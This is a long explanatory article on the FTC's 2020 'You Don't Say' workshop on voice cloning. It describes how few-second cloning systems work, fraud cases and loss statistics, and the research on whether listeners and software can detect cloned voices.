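# "You Don't Say": the FTC's January 2020 workshop on voice cloning

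## The workshop and how voice cloning worked in 2020

Voice cloning software produces new speech that sounds like a particular real person. It grew out of text-to-speech, an older technology that turns text into speech. A user types a sentence, and the cloning software speaks it in the copied voice. A recording or live call in a cloned voice that passes for the real person is an audio deepfake. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a half-day public workshop on voice cloning, titled "You Don't Say", in Washington on Tuesday 28 January 2020.

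The FTC is the federal agency that promotes competition and protects consumers, and it collects the public's complaints about fraud. Its spokesperson, Juliana Gruenwald Henderson, said in an email that the most common complaint at the time was about imposter scams, in which someone poses as a trusted person or organisation, with or without AI. She added that staff began planning the workshop after learning how fast machine learning was improving voice clones. *FTC says the tech behind audio deepfakes is getting better*, an article from the week of the workshop, reported her comments.

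When the FTC (2019) advertised the workshop on its business blog, it cited two frauds that already cost Americans millions of dollars a year without any cloning. In the grandparent scam, also called a family emergency scam, the caller poses as a relative in trouble who needs money at once. In the "CEO scam", a crook poses as a senior executive and tells an employee to transfer funds. Staff wanted to know what would happen once callers could also clone the voice of the person they were impersonating. In *FTC looking at benefits and potential abuses of voice cloning technologies*, by the Baltimore television station WMAR, FTC investigator Min Hee Kim described such a call. She hears her husband's voice saying that his phone has died, that he is calling from a friend's (which explains the unfamiliar number), and that a payment is due today.

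### The afternoon and its speakers

Anyone could attend free of charge or watch the webcast. The FTC's *You Don't Say* (2020) page gives the programme:

| Start | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | Opening | Min Hee Kim, FTC; Rohit Chopra, FTC Commissioner |
| 12:45 | The state of voice cloning technology | Patrick Traynor, University of Florida |
| 1:10 | Positives and negatives | John Costello, Boston Children's Hospital; Rebecca Damon, SAG-AFTRA (the union of US screen actors and broadcasters); Rupal Patel, VocaliD; Mona Sedky, Department of Justice |
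| 2:40 | Ethics | Rosalyn Berne, National Academy of Engineering; Leigh Hafrey, MIT Sloan School of Management; Ashish Jaiman, Microsoft; Kirsten Martin, George Washington University |
| 3:50 | Authentication, detection and mitigation | John Amein, ID R&D; Neil Johnson, adviser to DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency); Siwei Lyu, University at Albany; Patrick Traynor |
| 4:45 | Closing | Lois Greisman, FTC |

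The account of the speakers below is based on the FTC's event pages and press reports from that week, of which VentureBeat's is the fullest. It does not use the rough transcript that the FTC (2020) also posted. The reporters quoted some speakers at length but did not quote others, including three of the four ethics panellists.

Several speakers had a commercial stake in the subject, and the affiliations on the programme show only part of it. The FTC billed Traynor, who briefed the audience on how good clones had become, by his chair in engineering. His university web page, *Patrick G. Traynor*, lists Pindrop Security among three companies he co-founded. Pindrop sells software for telling real voices from faked ones, a business that Biometric Update's *Pindrop CEO demonstrates audio deepfake and discusses biometric fraud prevention* (2020) covered a few weeks after the workshop. The reporters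 do not record whether Traynor mentioned this connection from the stage. Amein's employer, ID R&D, sold software that detects whether a voice comes from a loudspeaker or a person. Patel had founded VocaliD, which builds synthetic voices, and Jaiman's employer let its customers make voice clones if they could show the speaker's consent.

According to VentureBeat, Chopra opened by telling the audience that Americans were losing trust in technology companies and that deepfakes might deepen the mistrust. He treated the voice as a biometric, a bodily trait that identifies a person, and said that losing control of one's biometrics posed "another level of peril". He said privacy had become "a national security issue and a personal security issue". The task, he said, was to work out how to control the technology and keep it out of the wrong hands, but his reported remarks include no proposal for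 a rule.

People had always been able to mimic one another, but Laura DeMartino, an associate director at the FTC, said that in the last few years it had become possible to clone voices "at scale using a very small audio sample". The reporters quoted the advice in Traynor's keynote on checking a suspicious call but left out his explanation of how the technology worked. Researchers had by then published the methods in detail.

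### From hours of recordings to a few seconds

For most of the 2010s, engineers copied a voice by recording one person reading for hours, pairing the audio with transcripts and training a speech synthesiser on the pairs. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported that a neural network with a single voice needed about 20 hours of audio. A network trained on 108 people at once needed only about 20 minutes from each, because the speakers shared most of its parameters, but it could speak only in those 108 voices.

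Arık's team, at the Chinese company Baidu, tried two ways of cloning a new speaker's voice. The first was to train an existing multi-speaker network a little further on a few transcribed clips of that person. Adjusting the whole network this way took between half a minute and five minutes, and required storing about 25 million parameters for each voice. The second used another network to estimate the new voice's characteristics directly from audio, with no transcript or further training. This took a few seconds and required storing only 512 numbers for each voice.

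Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google took the second route further in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). Their system chains three networks together and is the clearest example of the few-second voice cloning that worried the FTC.

The chain begins with an encoder. Its input is a short sample of the target's speech in the form of a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Its output is a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, which works like a set of coordinates: similar voices get nearby positions. Google trained the encoder on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two clips come from the same person. Jemine (2019), in *Real-time Voice Cloning*, a master's thesis at the University of Liège, sets out the procedure. Each training step takes 64 speakers with ten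 clips apiece. For every clip's embedding *e* and every speaker's average embedding *c*, the program computes

similarity = *w* · cos(*e*, *c*) + *b*

where cos(*e*, *c*) is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers (it equals 1 when they point the same way) and *w* and *b* are constants that the training also adjusts. The training then pushes the similarity up where the clip belongs to the speaker and down everywhere else. The wording of a clip is no help in this task, so the embedding comes to describe the voice and very little of what the person happened to say.

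The synthesiser then converts the new text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, attaches the same 256 numbers to every step of the sequence, and predicts a spectrogram of the sentence in that voice. Unlike the encoder, it has to be trained on transcribed speech. Google trained one version on 436 hours of audiobooks by 1,172 readers and another on 44 hours of clean studio speech by 109 people.

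The last network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. A spectrogram leaves out phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle, so no formula can recover a single correct waveform from it, and the vocoder has to fill in the missing information. Google used WaveNet, which generates audio one sample at a time, each conditioned on the samples before it. The vocoder doesn't receive the embedding because the spectrogram already contains everything that marks the voice. If *x* is the spectrogram of the short voice sample and *t* is the new text, the whole process is V(S(E(*x*), *t*)), where E, S and V are the encoder, synthesiser and vocoder.

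This method still needs hours of recordings, but they come from people other than the one being cloned. Google's encoder learned how voices differ by training on 36 million untranscribed clips from 18,000 voice search users, and the synthesiser learned to turn text into speech from recordings of a separate set of readers. This training happens only once. To clone a new voice, the encoder uses a few seconds of speech to place it in relation to other voices, without changing any parameters in the networks. How well this works depends heavily on how many speakers the encoder was trained on. When a smaller encoder was trained on about 1,200 speakers, listeners rated the clones' likeness to the original voices at 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.03 for the encoder trained on 18,000.

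Google released audio samples but no code. Jemine rebuilt the system, replaced WaveNet with a faster vocoder so that it could generate speech in real time or faster, and published what the thesis describes as the first open-source version. From 2019, anyone with a decent graphics card and the patience to set up the software could try the method for free.

### Testing the phrase "near-perfect"

The FTC told the public that researchers could now make a "near-perfect voice clone" from less than five seconds of speech. It cited no study, but the Google results can be used to check both the claimed quality and the amount of speech needed.

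Tests by Jia and colleagues support the five-second figure. They varied the length of the sample and had listeners rate how closely the cloned voice resembled the speaker's. One second of speech scored 2.85 out of 5, two seconds 3.17 and three seconds 3.31. Longer samples scored no higher, with five seconds at 3.28 and ten seconds at 3.18. The researchers attributed this limit to the embedding, which is too small to hold the extra information in a longer recording.

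"Near-perfect" is much harder to defend. In the main test, listeners heard pairs of clips and rated how alike the speakers sounded, ignoring content and audio quality. The two columns show results for the studio recordings (VCTK) and the audiobooks (LibriSpeech).

| A real recording of a person, paired with | VCTK | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Another real recording of the same person | 4.67 | 4.33 |
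| A clone from about five seconds of speech | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| A different person of the same gender | 2.25 | 1.83 |
| A person of a different gender | 1.15 | 1.04 |

The clone's likeness score was a little under halfway between that of a stranger of the same gender and that of the actual person. The clone reproduced gender, pitch and general timbre, but often not accent, partly because the encoder had learned only from North American speech. When the researchers trained the synthesiser on the studio recordings and used it to copy audiobook readers, likeness fell to 1.82, no better than a random stranger of the same gender.

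Software could also tell the copies from the real voices. The team enrolled ten real voices and ten synthetic copies in a speaker verification system, which distinguished the twenty with an error rate of 2.86 per cent. Jia and colleagues concluded that the speech resembled its target "but not well enough to be confusable with a real speaker". The free version probably started from an even worse position, because Google's own trial with the public recordings Jemine relied on scored only 2.54 for likeness.

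The clones did come close to perfect in sounding human. Listeners rated their naturalness at 4.20 and 4.12, against 4.49 and 4.42 for real speech. The FTC's phrase doesn't distinguish between sounding human and sounding like a particular person. In fairness to the agency, the Google paper was a year and a half old by the workshop, and better imitations had appeared since, with VentureBeat singling out those by Facebook, Imperial College London and the Toronto firm Dessa. A rater comparing two clips side by side is also a stricter judge than a frightened relative on a poor phone line. Still, for a clone made from under five seconds of audio, "natural-sounding and recognisably similar" would have been closer to the published evidence than "near-perfect".

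The phrase is now close to true. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), a technical blog post, says that cloning a voice takes a few seconds of speech and that the best results sound almost exactly like the real person. Cloning no longer takes much skill, either. Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) summarises an investigation of six popular cloning apps, which found that it was easy to copy people's voices without their knowledge.

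### What the technology was for

Jia and colleagues saw their system as a way to give a voice back to people who have lost their own and so can no longer supply many recordings. Costello, who works at Boston Children's Hospital with patients who speak with great difficulty or not at all, made the case for this use on the first panel, where Sedky also warned about crime. He spoke of people with autism, Huntington's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those of speech. He said a voice is "our acoustical fingerprint" and matters to listeners as well as to the speaker. He played a film from Google's sister company DeepMind about re-creating the voice of Tim Shaw, a former American football player with ALS. He also argued that a good synthetic voice gives a patient some independence at home, because more and more household equipment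 responds to spoken commands.

Patients who know that they will lose their speech can "bank" it by recording themselves while they are still able to. A bank of recorded phrases contains only what the patient thought to record, but cloning software can speak any text, including, as Costello put it, "things they never thought to bank". A voice that someone would want to use every day seemed to need far more audio than the five seconds used in a laboratory demonstration. Shortly before the workshop, Matthew Aylett of the Scottish company CereProc, which had cloned the voices of the film critic Roger Ebert and the radio reporter Jamie Dupree, told WMAR that people should set aside a few hours in a quiet room.

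Patel, also a professor at Northeastern University, explained how VocaliD built voices for people who had never been able to speak and so had no speech to bank. The company collected speech from many volunteers, recorded whatever sounds the client could make, and looked for the volunteer whose voice was probably closest to the one the client would have had. CereProc had done something comparable for a 12-year-old boy with cerebral palsy who wanted to sound his age. The workshop's evidence for these uses came from a clinician and a founder with a product to sell, and the reporters recorded no figures on how many patients had such a voice or how they fared with it. But the benefit to someone like Dupree, who went on working in radio after losing his voice, is hard to dispute.

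Patel's other suggestions were more speculative. Doctors and social workers might lend their voices to digital avatars to stay in touch with more patients than they could see in person. Companies had a more practical reason to clone voices. An actor who voices a brand, such as Stephanie Courtney, who plays Flo in ads for the insurer Progressive, may also have to record telephone menus and training courses, then return to the studio whenever the script changes. Patel argued that a clone could do that work, leaving the actor free for more creative jobs while still collecting residuals, the payments performers receive when a company reuses a recording. Damon, who represented the performers, wanted them to decide how their voices were used.

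## How a cloned voice is used in fraud

Mona Sedky, a Justice Department prosecutor who specialises in online fraud, introduced herself to the workshop as the "voice of doom". According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, she argued that computer criminals had usually preferred not to speak to their victims because a conversation leaves "fingerprints" that make the criminal easier to catch. Talking also takes time, which costs money, and many criminals "are bad at it". A caller from abroad, for example, may have an accent that reveals the deception.

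Sedky thought cloning lowered all three barriers. Criminals can produce synthetic voices cheaply and in quantity, without any talent for mimicry. Cloning alone does less to prevent tracing, since it disguises the caller's voice but not the phone records or the path of the money, but Sedky was speaking of clones combined with tools that hide where a call comes from. She said there had already been "an enormous uptick in communication-focused crime", though the reporters recorded no figures for it.

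She expected more grandparent scams and more business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. She called the latter the "single largest financial injury" of any computer crime at the time. Companies were getting better at spotting phishing emails, which appear to come from someone the recipient trusts, but a criminal could now follow the email with a call in that person's voice. VentureBeat also reported predictions that blackmailers could add fake audio to a fabricated sexual video, and that someone posing as a chief executive could hold a bogus earnings call to move a company's share price or sabotage a competitor.

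Her account of the incentives is plausible, but the grandparent and CEO scams had already shown that plenty of criminals were willing to talk without a clone. Some of the largest frauds have since relied on cheap or forced labour. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts 2025 losses to the two main call-centre frauds, fake technical support and government impersonation, at more than $2.9 billion. The gangs in Southeast Asia behind most cryptocurrency investment scams use trafficked people to run them.

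A cloned voice is most useful to a fraudster when the victim already knows the voice. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC in a comment that a fraudster needs no particular voice to pose as a bank or government employee, but that a copy of a relative's voice makes the grandparent scam far more believable. A copy of a boss's voice should likewise make a scam more believable to an employee who knows how the boss sounds.

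### The UK energy company

The kind of business fraud Sedky predicted seemed to have already happened. Neil Johnson, the DARPA adviser, told the workshop that a UK company had lost about $220,000 after someone spoofed the chief executive's voice to obtain a wire transfer, according to *FTC says the tech behind audio deepfakes is getting better*. *That Panicky Call From A Relative?*, an NPR story republished by LAist, dates what is evidently the same case to 2019 and gives the sum as $243,000. It says the target was an energy firm and the scammers impersonated the chief executive's boss.

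The two sums are probably the same amount in different currencies. A euro was worth about $1.10 in 2019, so €220,000 was roughly $243,000, and someone may have changed the currency sign without converting the number. The accounts of whose voice it was are also consistent if the caller posed as the chief executive of a parent company.

The fraud itself is not in much doubt, but it is much less certain that software produced the voice. Neither account mentions a recording, a forensic analysis or an arrest, and a good human mimic on an ordinary phone line could have achieved the same result. VentureBeat added that the security firm Symantec had come across at least three cases of deepfake voice fraud by September 2019, but gave no details.

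### Calls from relatives

In March 2023 the FTC warned in a consumer alert that a scammer could clone a family member's voice with only a cloning program and a short clip of the person speaking, which might come from something posted online. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told NPR that cloning had once required "a sophisticated operation" but that falling costs had made it available to "small-time crooks". When NPR asked how many people had reported losing money this way, an FTC spokesperson could not give an estimate.

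The agency therefore did not know how common the method was when it warned about it, and the cases in the press were suggestive at best. At least eight older people in Canada had lost a combined $200,000 earlier that year in what LAist called an "apparent" voice-cloning scam. Newser's *FTC Warns of 'Terrifying' Phone Scam Driven by AI* reports that a supposed lawyer told Benjamin Perkin's elderly parents that their son was in jail and needed money, and they paid more than $15,000.

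*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, received from an unknown number in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like her daughter crying, apologising and saying that she was scared. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He eventually sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When she found nobody there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work all day.

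Del Mastro gave her account to a television station under her own name, and the local police are investigating, so the fraud is fairly well established. The evidence that the voice was cloned is weaker. She recognized it as her daughter's from a short burst of sobbing that the caller cut off, and a terrified parent might mistake a stranger's crying for her child's.

The case also complicates Sedky's argument about time and skill. If the voice was a clone, it was heard for a few moments, while a person spent all morning bullying the victim and directing her from one transfer to the next. The clone would have made the threat believable but saved the criminal little labour.

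The FTC has continued to warn about voice cloning. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) describes a November 2026 alert about scammers who clone a loved one's voice. Grandparent scams using cloned voices very probably happen, given how easy the tools have become to use, but the published cases cannot show how common these scams are.

### Companies, blackmail and share prices

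LAist reports that in early 2020 someone used a cloned voice to talk a Hong Kong bank manager into making large transfers. The most expensive example, also a business fraud in Hong Kong, came in 2024, when a finance worker at the British engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with the company's supposed chief financial officer. Arshad writes that the worker first suspected phishing but dropped the suspicion because the other people on the call, all of them fakes, looked and sounded like colleagues. Sedky described almost exactly this sequence, in which a live conversation overcomes an employee's distrust of a message. But the fraudsters faked faces as well as voices, so it is unclear whether cloned voices alone would have convinced the worker.

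Reported losses to business email compromise have not surged overall. Companies and individuals reported losing $2.95 billion to it in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. Losses to investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, are now far higher than those to business email compromise, which Sedky ranked first.

There is little evidence for her prediction about sexual extortion as it applies to cloned voices. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, but it describes an older method, in which the criminal persuades someone to send intimate pictures, or claims to have them already, and threatens to publish them. The bureau gives no count of cases involving synthetic audio. Such cases may exist, since some extortion complaints mention AI, but a blackmailer who has real pictures does not need a cloned voice.

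There is even less evidence for the fake earnings call. The FBI describes no such call in its discussion of AI and fraud, and none appears in the press coverage of the later cases. The closest example is the bogus investment club, which recruits investors with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. The fraudster takes money directly from people who believe the endorsement. A fake earnings call meant to move a share price would have to fool a whole market, probably including journalists and analysts who can ring the company.

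Some later uses fall outside Sedky's reported predictions. In 2025 an impostor used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact other politicians. The FBI publicly warned in May and again in December of that year about malicious messages sent in the names of senior US officials. It also describes job applicants who use spoofed or possibly deepfaked voices in online interviews. They usually appear to want access to the employer's computer network, so the first loss may not be money.

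### What the loss figures count

Consumers reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, the FTC (2026) announced in June, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The category covers every kind of impersonation by any means of contact, so the increase doesn't by itself show that voice-cloning fraud has grown. According to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of the agency's summary, there were more than a million such reports in 2025. Reports of government imposters rose 40 per cent, partly because of text messages demanding payment of non-existent road tolls, a scam that doesn't require a cloned voice.

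Reported losses from other kinds of fraud also grew faster, so imposter scams make up a smaller share of the total than they did in 2020. Lois Greisman, the FTC official who had closed the workshop, told Congress in 2026 that total reported fraud losses had risen by nearly 430 per cent since 2020 (PYMNTS, *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*). The use of cloning in imposter scams may still have grown, but the threefold rise in losses from these scams is not evidence that it did.

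The FBI comes closer to a count, having received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it marked as "AI related", with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. The table compares some of the AI-related complaints with the totals for the same crimes.

| Crime reported to the FBI, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
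|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.05 billion | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud, including grandparent scams | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | $122 million | $3 million |

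Investment fraud accounts for about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses. Victims reported losing far less, just over $5 million, to "distress" scams, the FBI's other name for grandparent scams and the category closest to the workshop's subject. The bureau does not say how many of those callers used a synthetic voice, so the figure is not a precise measure of losses to cloning. Its breakdown by crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the losses, so the true numbers for each crime may be higher.

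A complaint only has to mention artificial intelligence to count as "AI related". The label covers emails written by a chatbot and fake dating profiles as well as cloned voices. A complaint about a bogus AI trading program would count even if the fraudster had used no AI, while a victim who never suspected AI would probably not mention it. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related investment losses and total investment losses shows that many victims do not realise AI may have played a part. This doesn't follow, because the gap would look the same if most of those frauds involved no AI.

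Reports of family scams may instead overstate the use of cloning. Victims usually learn within hours that their relative was safe, and a clone then seems the obvious explanation for why they recognised the voice, whether or not the caller used one.

All these totals also omit the losses of the many people who never come forward. The FTC's annual report on fraud against people aged 60 and over, published in October 2026, shows how large that omission could be. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, reports that older adults told the agency they lost $3 billion in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020. The FTC estimated the real losses at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion.

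The estimate is so wide because the FTC does not know how often people report large losses. Losses of more than $100,000 made up 6 per cent of older adults' loss reports but 70 per cent of the money reported lost. The true total is towards the lower end if most people who lose that much complain, and many times higher if they report as rarely as everyone else. Older adults' median loss was much higher for frauds that began with a phone call than for those that began on social media, the most common starting point. But the report contains no data on scams that used AI. The FTC had still not published a count of scams that use a relative's cloned voice more than three years after its first alert about them.

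Surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking people directly. According to Arshad, Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, and 12 per cent of the scams in their survey involved AI or a deepfake. That share is several times the FBI's 2 per cent, but it still depends on victims knowing what had fooled them and does not separate cloned voices from other uses of AI.

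The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried instead to scale up the FBI's data. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the group's estimate that true losses were more than seven times the reported ones, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. The AI figure is almost exactly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor. If the group calculated it that way, the estimate has every weakness of the "AI related" label and also depends on the assumption that victims of AI fraud file complaints as often as other victims.

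Agencies would need to agree on what they are counting to produce better numbers. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that they develop a common definition of scams and a government-wide estimate of their cost. The FBI disagreed with both ideas, and the FTC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations addressed to it.

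## Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Victims usually have to guess whether a fraudster's voice came from software, which is one reason the figures on voice-cloning fraud are so poor. The workshop's third panel discussed ways to test whether a voice is cloned. Its members, and Costello on the first panel, suggested several, but each had a gap that a fraudster could exploit over the phone.

### Loudspeakers, caller ID and fingerprints

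Software from John Amein's company, ID R&D, distinguished a loudspeaker from a human vocal tract by examining features such as prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), phase, frequency and tone, according to VentureBeat. This is a form of liveness detection, which tests whether a person is speaking now. A better clone does not automatically defeat it, because even a perfect recording of the real person has to be played through a loudspeaker to reach a microphone.

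A fraudster on the phone doesn't need a loudspeaker. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an account of a contest for detection software, explains that a caller to a telephone bank can send synthetic speech directly down the line, bypassing the microphone. Looking for a loudspeaker therefore protects a device in a room, such as a voice-controlled lock, better than it protects a call centre or a grandparent.

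Neil Johnson described work under MediFor, DARPA's programme for detecting manipulated media. The work aimed to tell real speech from synthetic even when speaker-identification software had failed. Some of the programs combined the sound of a voice with other signals, including caller ID and compression levels. For example, a clone that sounds flawless might come from a number in the wrong country. Johnson wanted to give each piece of media "some kind of trust value" rather than just label it real or fake.

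Caller ID helps little when fraudsters can fake the number, and even a genuine number doesn't reveal the caller's intentions. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes an earlier test of a green "Verified Number" label on incoming calls. The label helped people decide to trust a call but did not help them tell whether it was a scam. In a family emergency scam, the caller can also explain away an unfamiliar number, as in Min Hee Kim's example of a husband borrowing a friend's phone.

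Costello proposed adding an audio fingerprint to every generated voice. This is a watermark, an embedded signal that lets software identify the audio's origin. It would work only if developers of cloning software add the signal and users leave it in. Anyone running open-source software such as Jemine's can delete the step that adds it. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) warned that fraudsters may also remove a watermark or distort the audio until it passes as authentic. A bank that wrongly marked a clone as genuine could do more harm than one that didn't check.

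### Lyu's five-year forecast

Siwei Lyu thought people might learn to spot fakes by ear. He predicted that within five years, by January 2025, consumers would have heard enough audio deepfakes to "develop some kind of immune system to this kind of thing". VentureBeat cited some support for this, a 2019 study in which people got better at spotting fake photographs when they received feedback.

The most direct test compares listeners near the start of that period with listeners after it. For *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), 472 people played an online game in which they heard clips one at a time and called each real or fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran the game again with 1,768 people and fakes from 138 systems instead of 13. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked and saw the right answer after each guess.

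Two other recent experiments used clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers and asked 300 people to judge single clips. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested 40 real voices against their clones on two groups of 50 listeners. The second group also heard 40 AI voices that were not copies of any particular person.

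| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes judged correctly | Real voices judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second group | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong's players spotted fakes about as well as those of 2021, but they mistook real speech for fake much more often. They caught about 75 per cent of fakes from older kinds of system but only 61.3 per cent of those from newer commercial services, almost the same as Barrington's figure. The drop on real voices is harder to interpret, because the 2026 game drew on collections of real speech published after the first game, and some of those clips may have sounded stranger.

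Lavan's listeners did worst. The standard measure of how well people tell two things apart is

d′ = *z*(share of real voices called human) − *z*(share of clones called human)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means no ability at all. With 62 per cent of real voices and 58 per cent of clones called human, d′ comes to about 0.10, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test was harder than everyday listening, however, because the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every clip. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 listening studies and found that breathing and background noise were among the clues people said they used.

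Someone who answers a call from a supposed relative has a different task, deciding whether the voice is that relative's. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to a separate group of 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely gave that answer for two different people with similar voices. Clones have therefore improved greatly since Google's 2018 system.

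Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a clone. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who heard a clone of a professor they knew identified it as a clone only 37 per cent of the time. That was one voice in one study, and a spouse or parent knows a voice far better than a student does. Of the 12 studies that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, five found accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent and six found less, even though many used older fakes.

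Lyu's forecast depended on people learning from exposure, and the evidence for this is thin. Müller and Choong's players scored 67 per cent in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15, then stopped improving at about 20. Even that small gain may be partly because better players kept going for longer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, listened to about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 more. Their scores barely changed, but after the training their brain activity showed different responses to human and synthetic speech, so longer or better-designed practice might achieve more.

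Lyu no longer seems to expect listening alone to be enough. In *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) conclude that people can't reliably detect AI-generated voices by ear in realistic conditions, even after short training. They recommend combining awareness with automated safeguards.

The forecast was wrong about accuracy. Listeners may have become more suspicious, which Müller and Choong regard as a danger because people could start to dismiss genuine recordings in court or in the news. Suspicion does less harm on the phone, where someone who doubts a real call from a grandson and checks it loses a few minutes. The experiments also leave out what the caller says, and an urgent demand for money may be a better warning than anything in the voice.

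### How well software detects clones

Software can use differences that people overlook. Sun and colleagues explain that many speech generators learn by minimising their average error, which pulls each voice towards the population average and removes some of what makes it individual. The accent may also slip on a rare word, and habits such as a creaky voice or a drawn-out last syllable are hard to reproduce in the right places. A detector trained on labelled real and fake clips gives each new clip a score, and its operator chooses the score at which to call a clip fake.

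Moving that threshold to miss fewer fakes causes more false alarms, and vice versa. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error have the same rate, so lower is better. In the 2019 ASVspoof contest, the benchmark closest in time to the workshop, the best entry for detecting synthetic and converted speech combined seven detectors and had an equal error rate of 0.22 per cent. The runner-up's rate was 1.86 per cent, and the leading entries that used a single detector had rates of about 4 to 7 per cent.

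The winning figure looks close to a solution but may not hold for phone calls. Although the test included fakes from 11 systems that the teams had not seen in training, its real speech consisted of sentences read aloud in a chamber built to suppress echoes. In a separate part of the contest, on recordings replayed through loudspeakers, detectors that had done well in simulated rooms did much worse on real replays. Nautsch and colleagues thought the most likely reason was background noise, which is common on phone calls.

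The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their 2026 game was right 94.5 per cent of the time, far better than the players. It was less accurate on some of the newest kinds of fake, scoring 83.7 per cent on speech from systems built like language models and 84.7 per cent on speech from those using diffusion, a technique that turns random noise into sound step by step. It was trained on a mix of public and internal data, which may have included speech from some of the systems used in the test. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and had released its own detector shortly before the workshop.

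These results don't show how well a detector would work during a call. Barrington and colleagues note that most detection methods analyse a recording afterwards, and that detecting a fake in real time remains a serious technical challenge. Monitoring every call would also raise privacy concerns.

People do better than detection software in some respects. Traynor's research group tested both in a 2024 study led by Kevin Warren. The listeners were right 73 per cent of the time, according to Barrington and colleagues. Sun and colleagues report that the listeners recognised real speech as real more often than several of the detectors did, and caught some robotic or low-quality fakes that the software missed. The listeners relied on language and intuition, but Müller and Choong point out that preconceptions about accents and noise also misled them.

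### Why most alarms could be false

False alarms matter because nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 calls use a cloned voice and that a detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether the voice is real or cloned. It catches 95 of the clones but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged calls are clones.

The first row of the table shows this case. The second uses the 2019 winner's error rate for the detector, and the third applies the original detector to a much smaller group of suspicious calls. All three rows use invented numbers of calls and clones.

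| Calls | Clones among them | Error rate | Clones caught | False alarms | Flagged calls that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.22% | about 100 | about 220 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

Narrowing down which calls to test helps more here than using a detector that makes less than a twentieth as many errors. This is the best argument for combining signals, as Johnson described. A bank could run the voice test only when a caller using a new number asks for a large transfer, although it would miss any cloned voices in the calls it didn't test.

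The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after a call is flagged. Asking 4,995 genuine callers one more security question might be tolerable, but blocking them would not be. A warning on a personal phone is harder to get right, because people will probably learn to ignore it if it repeatedly flags their relatives by mistake.

### The Voice Cloning Challenge

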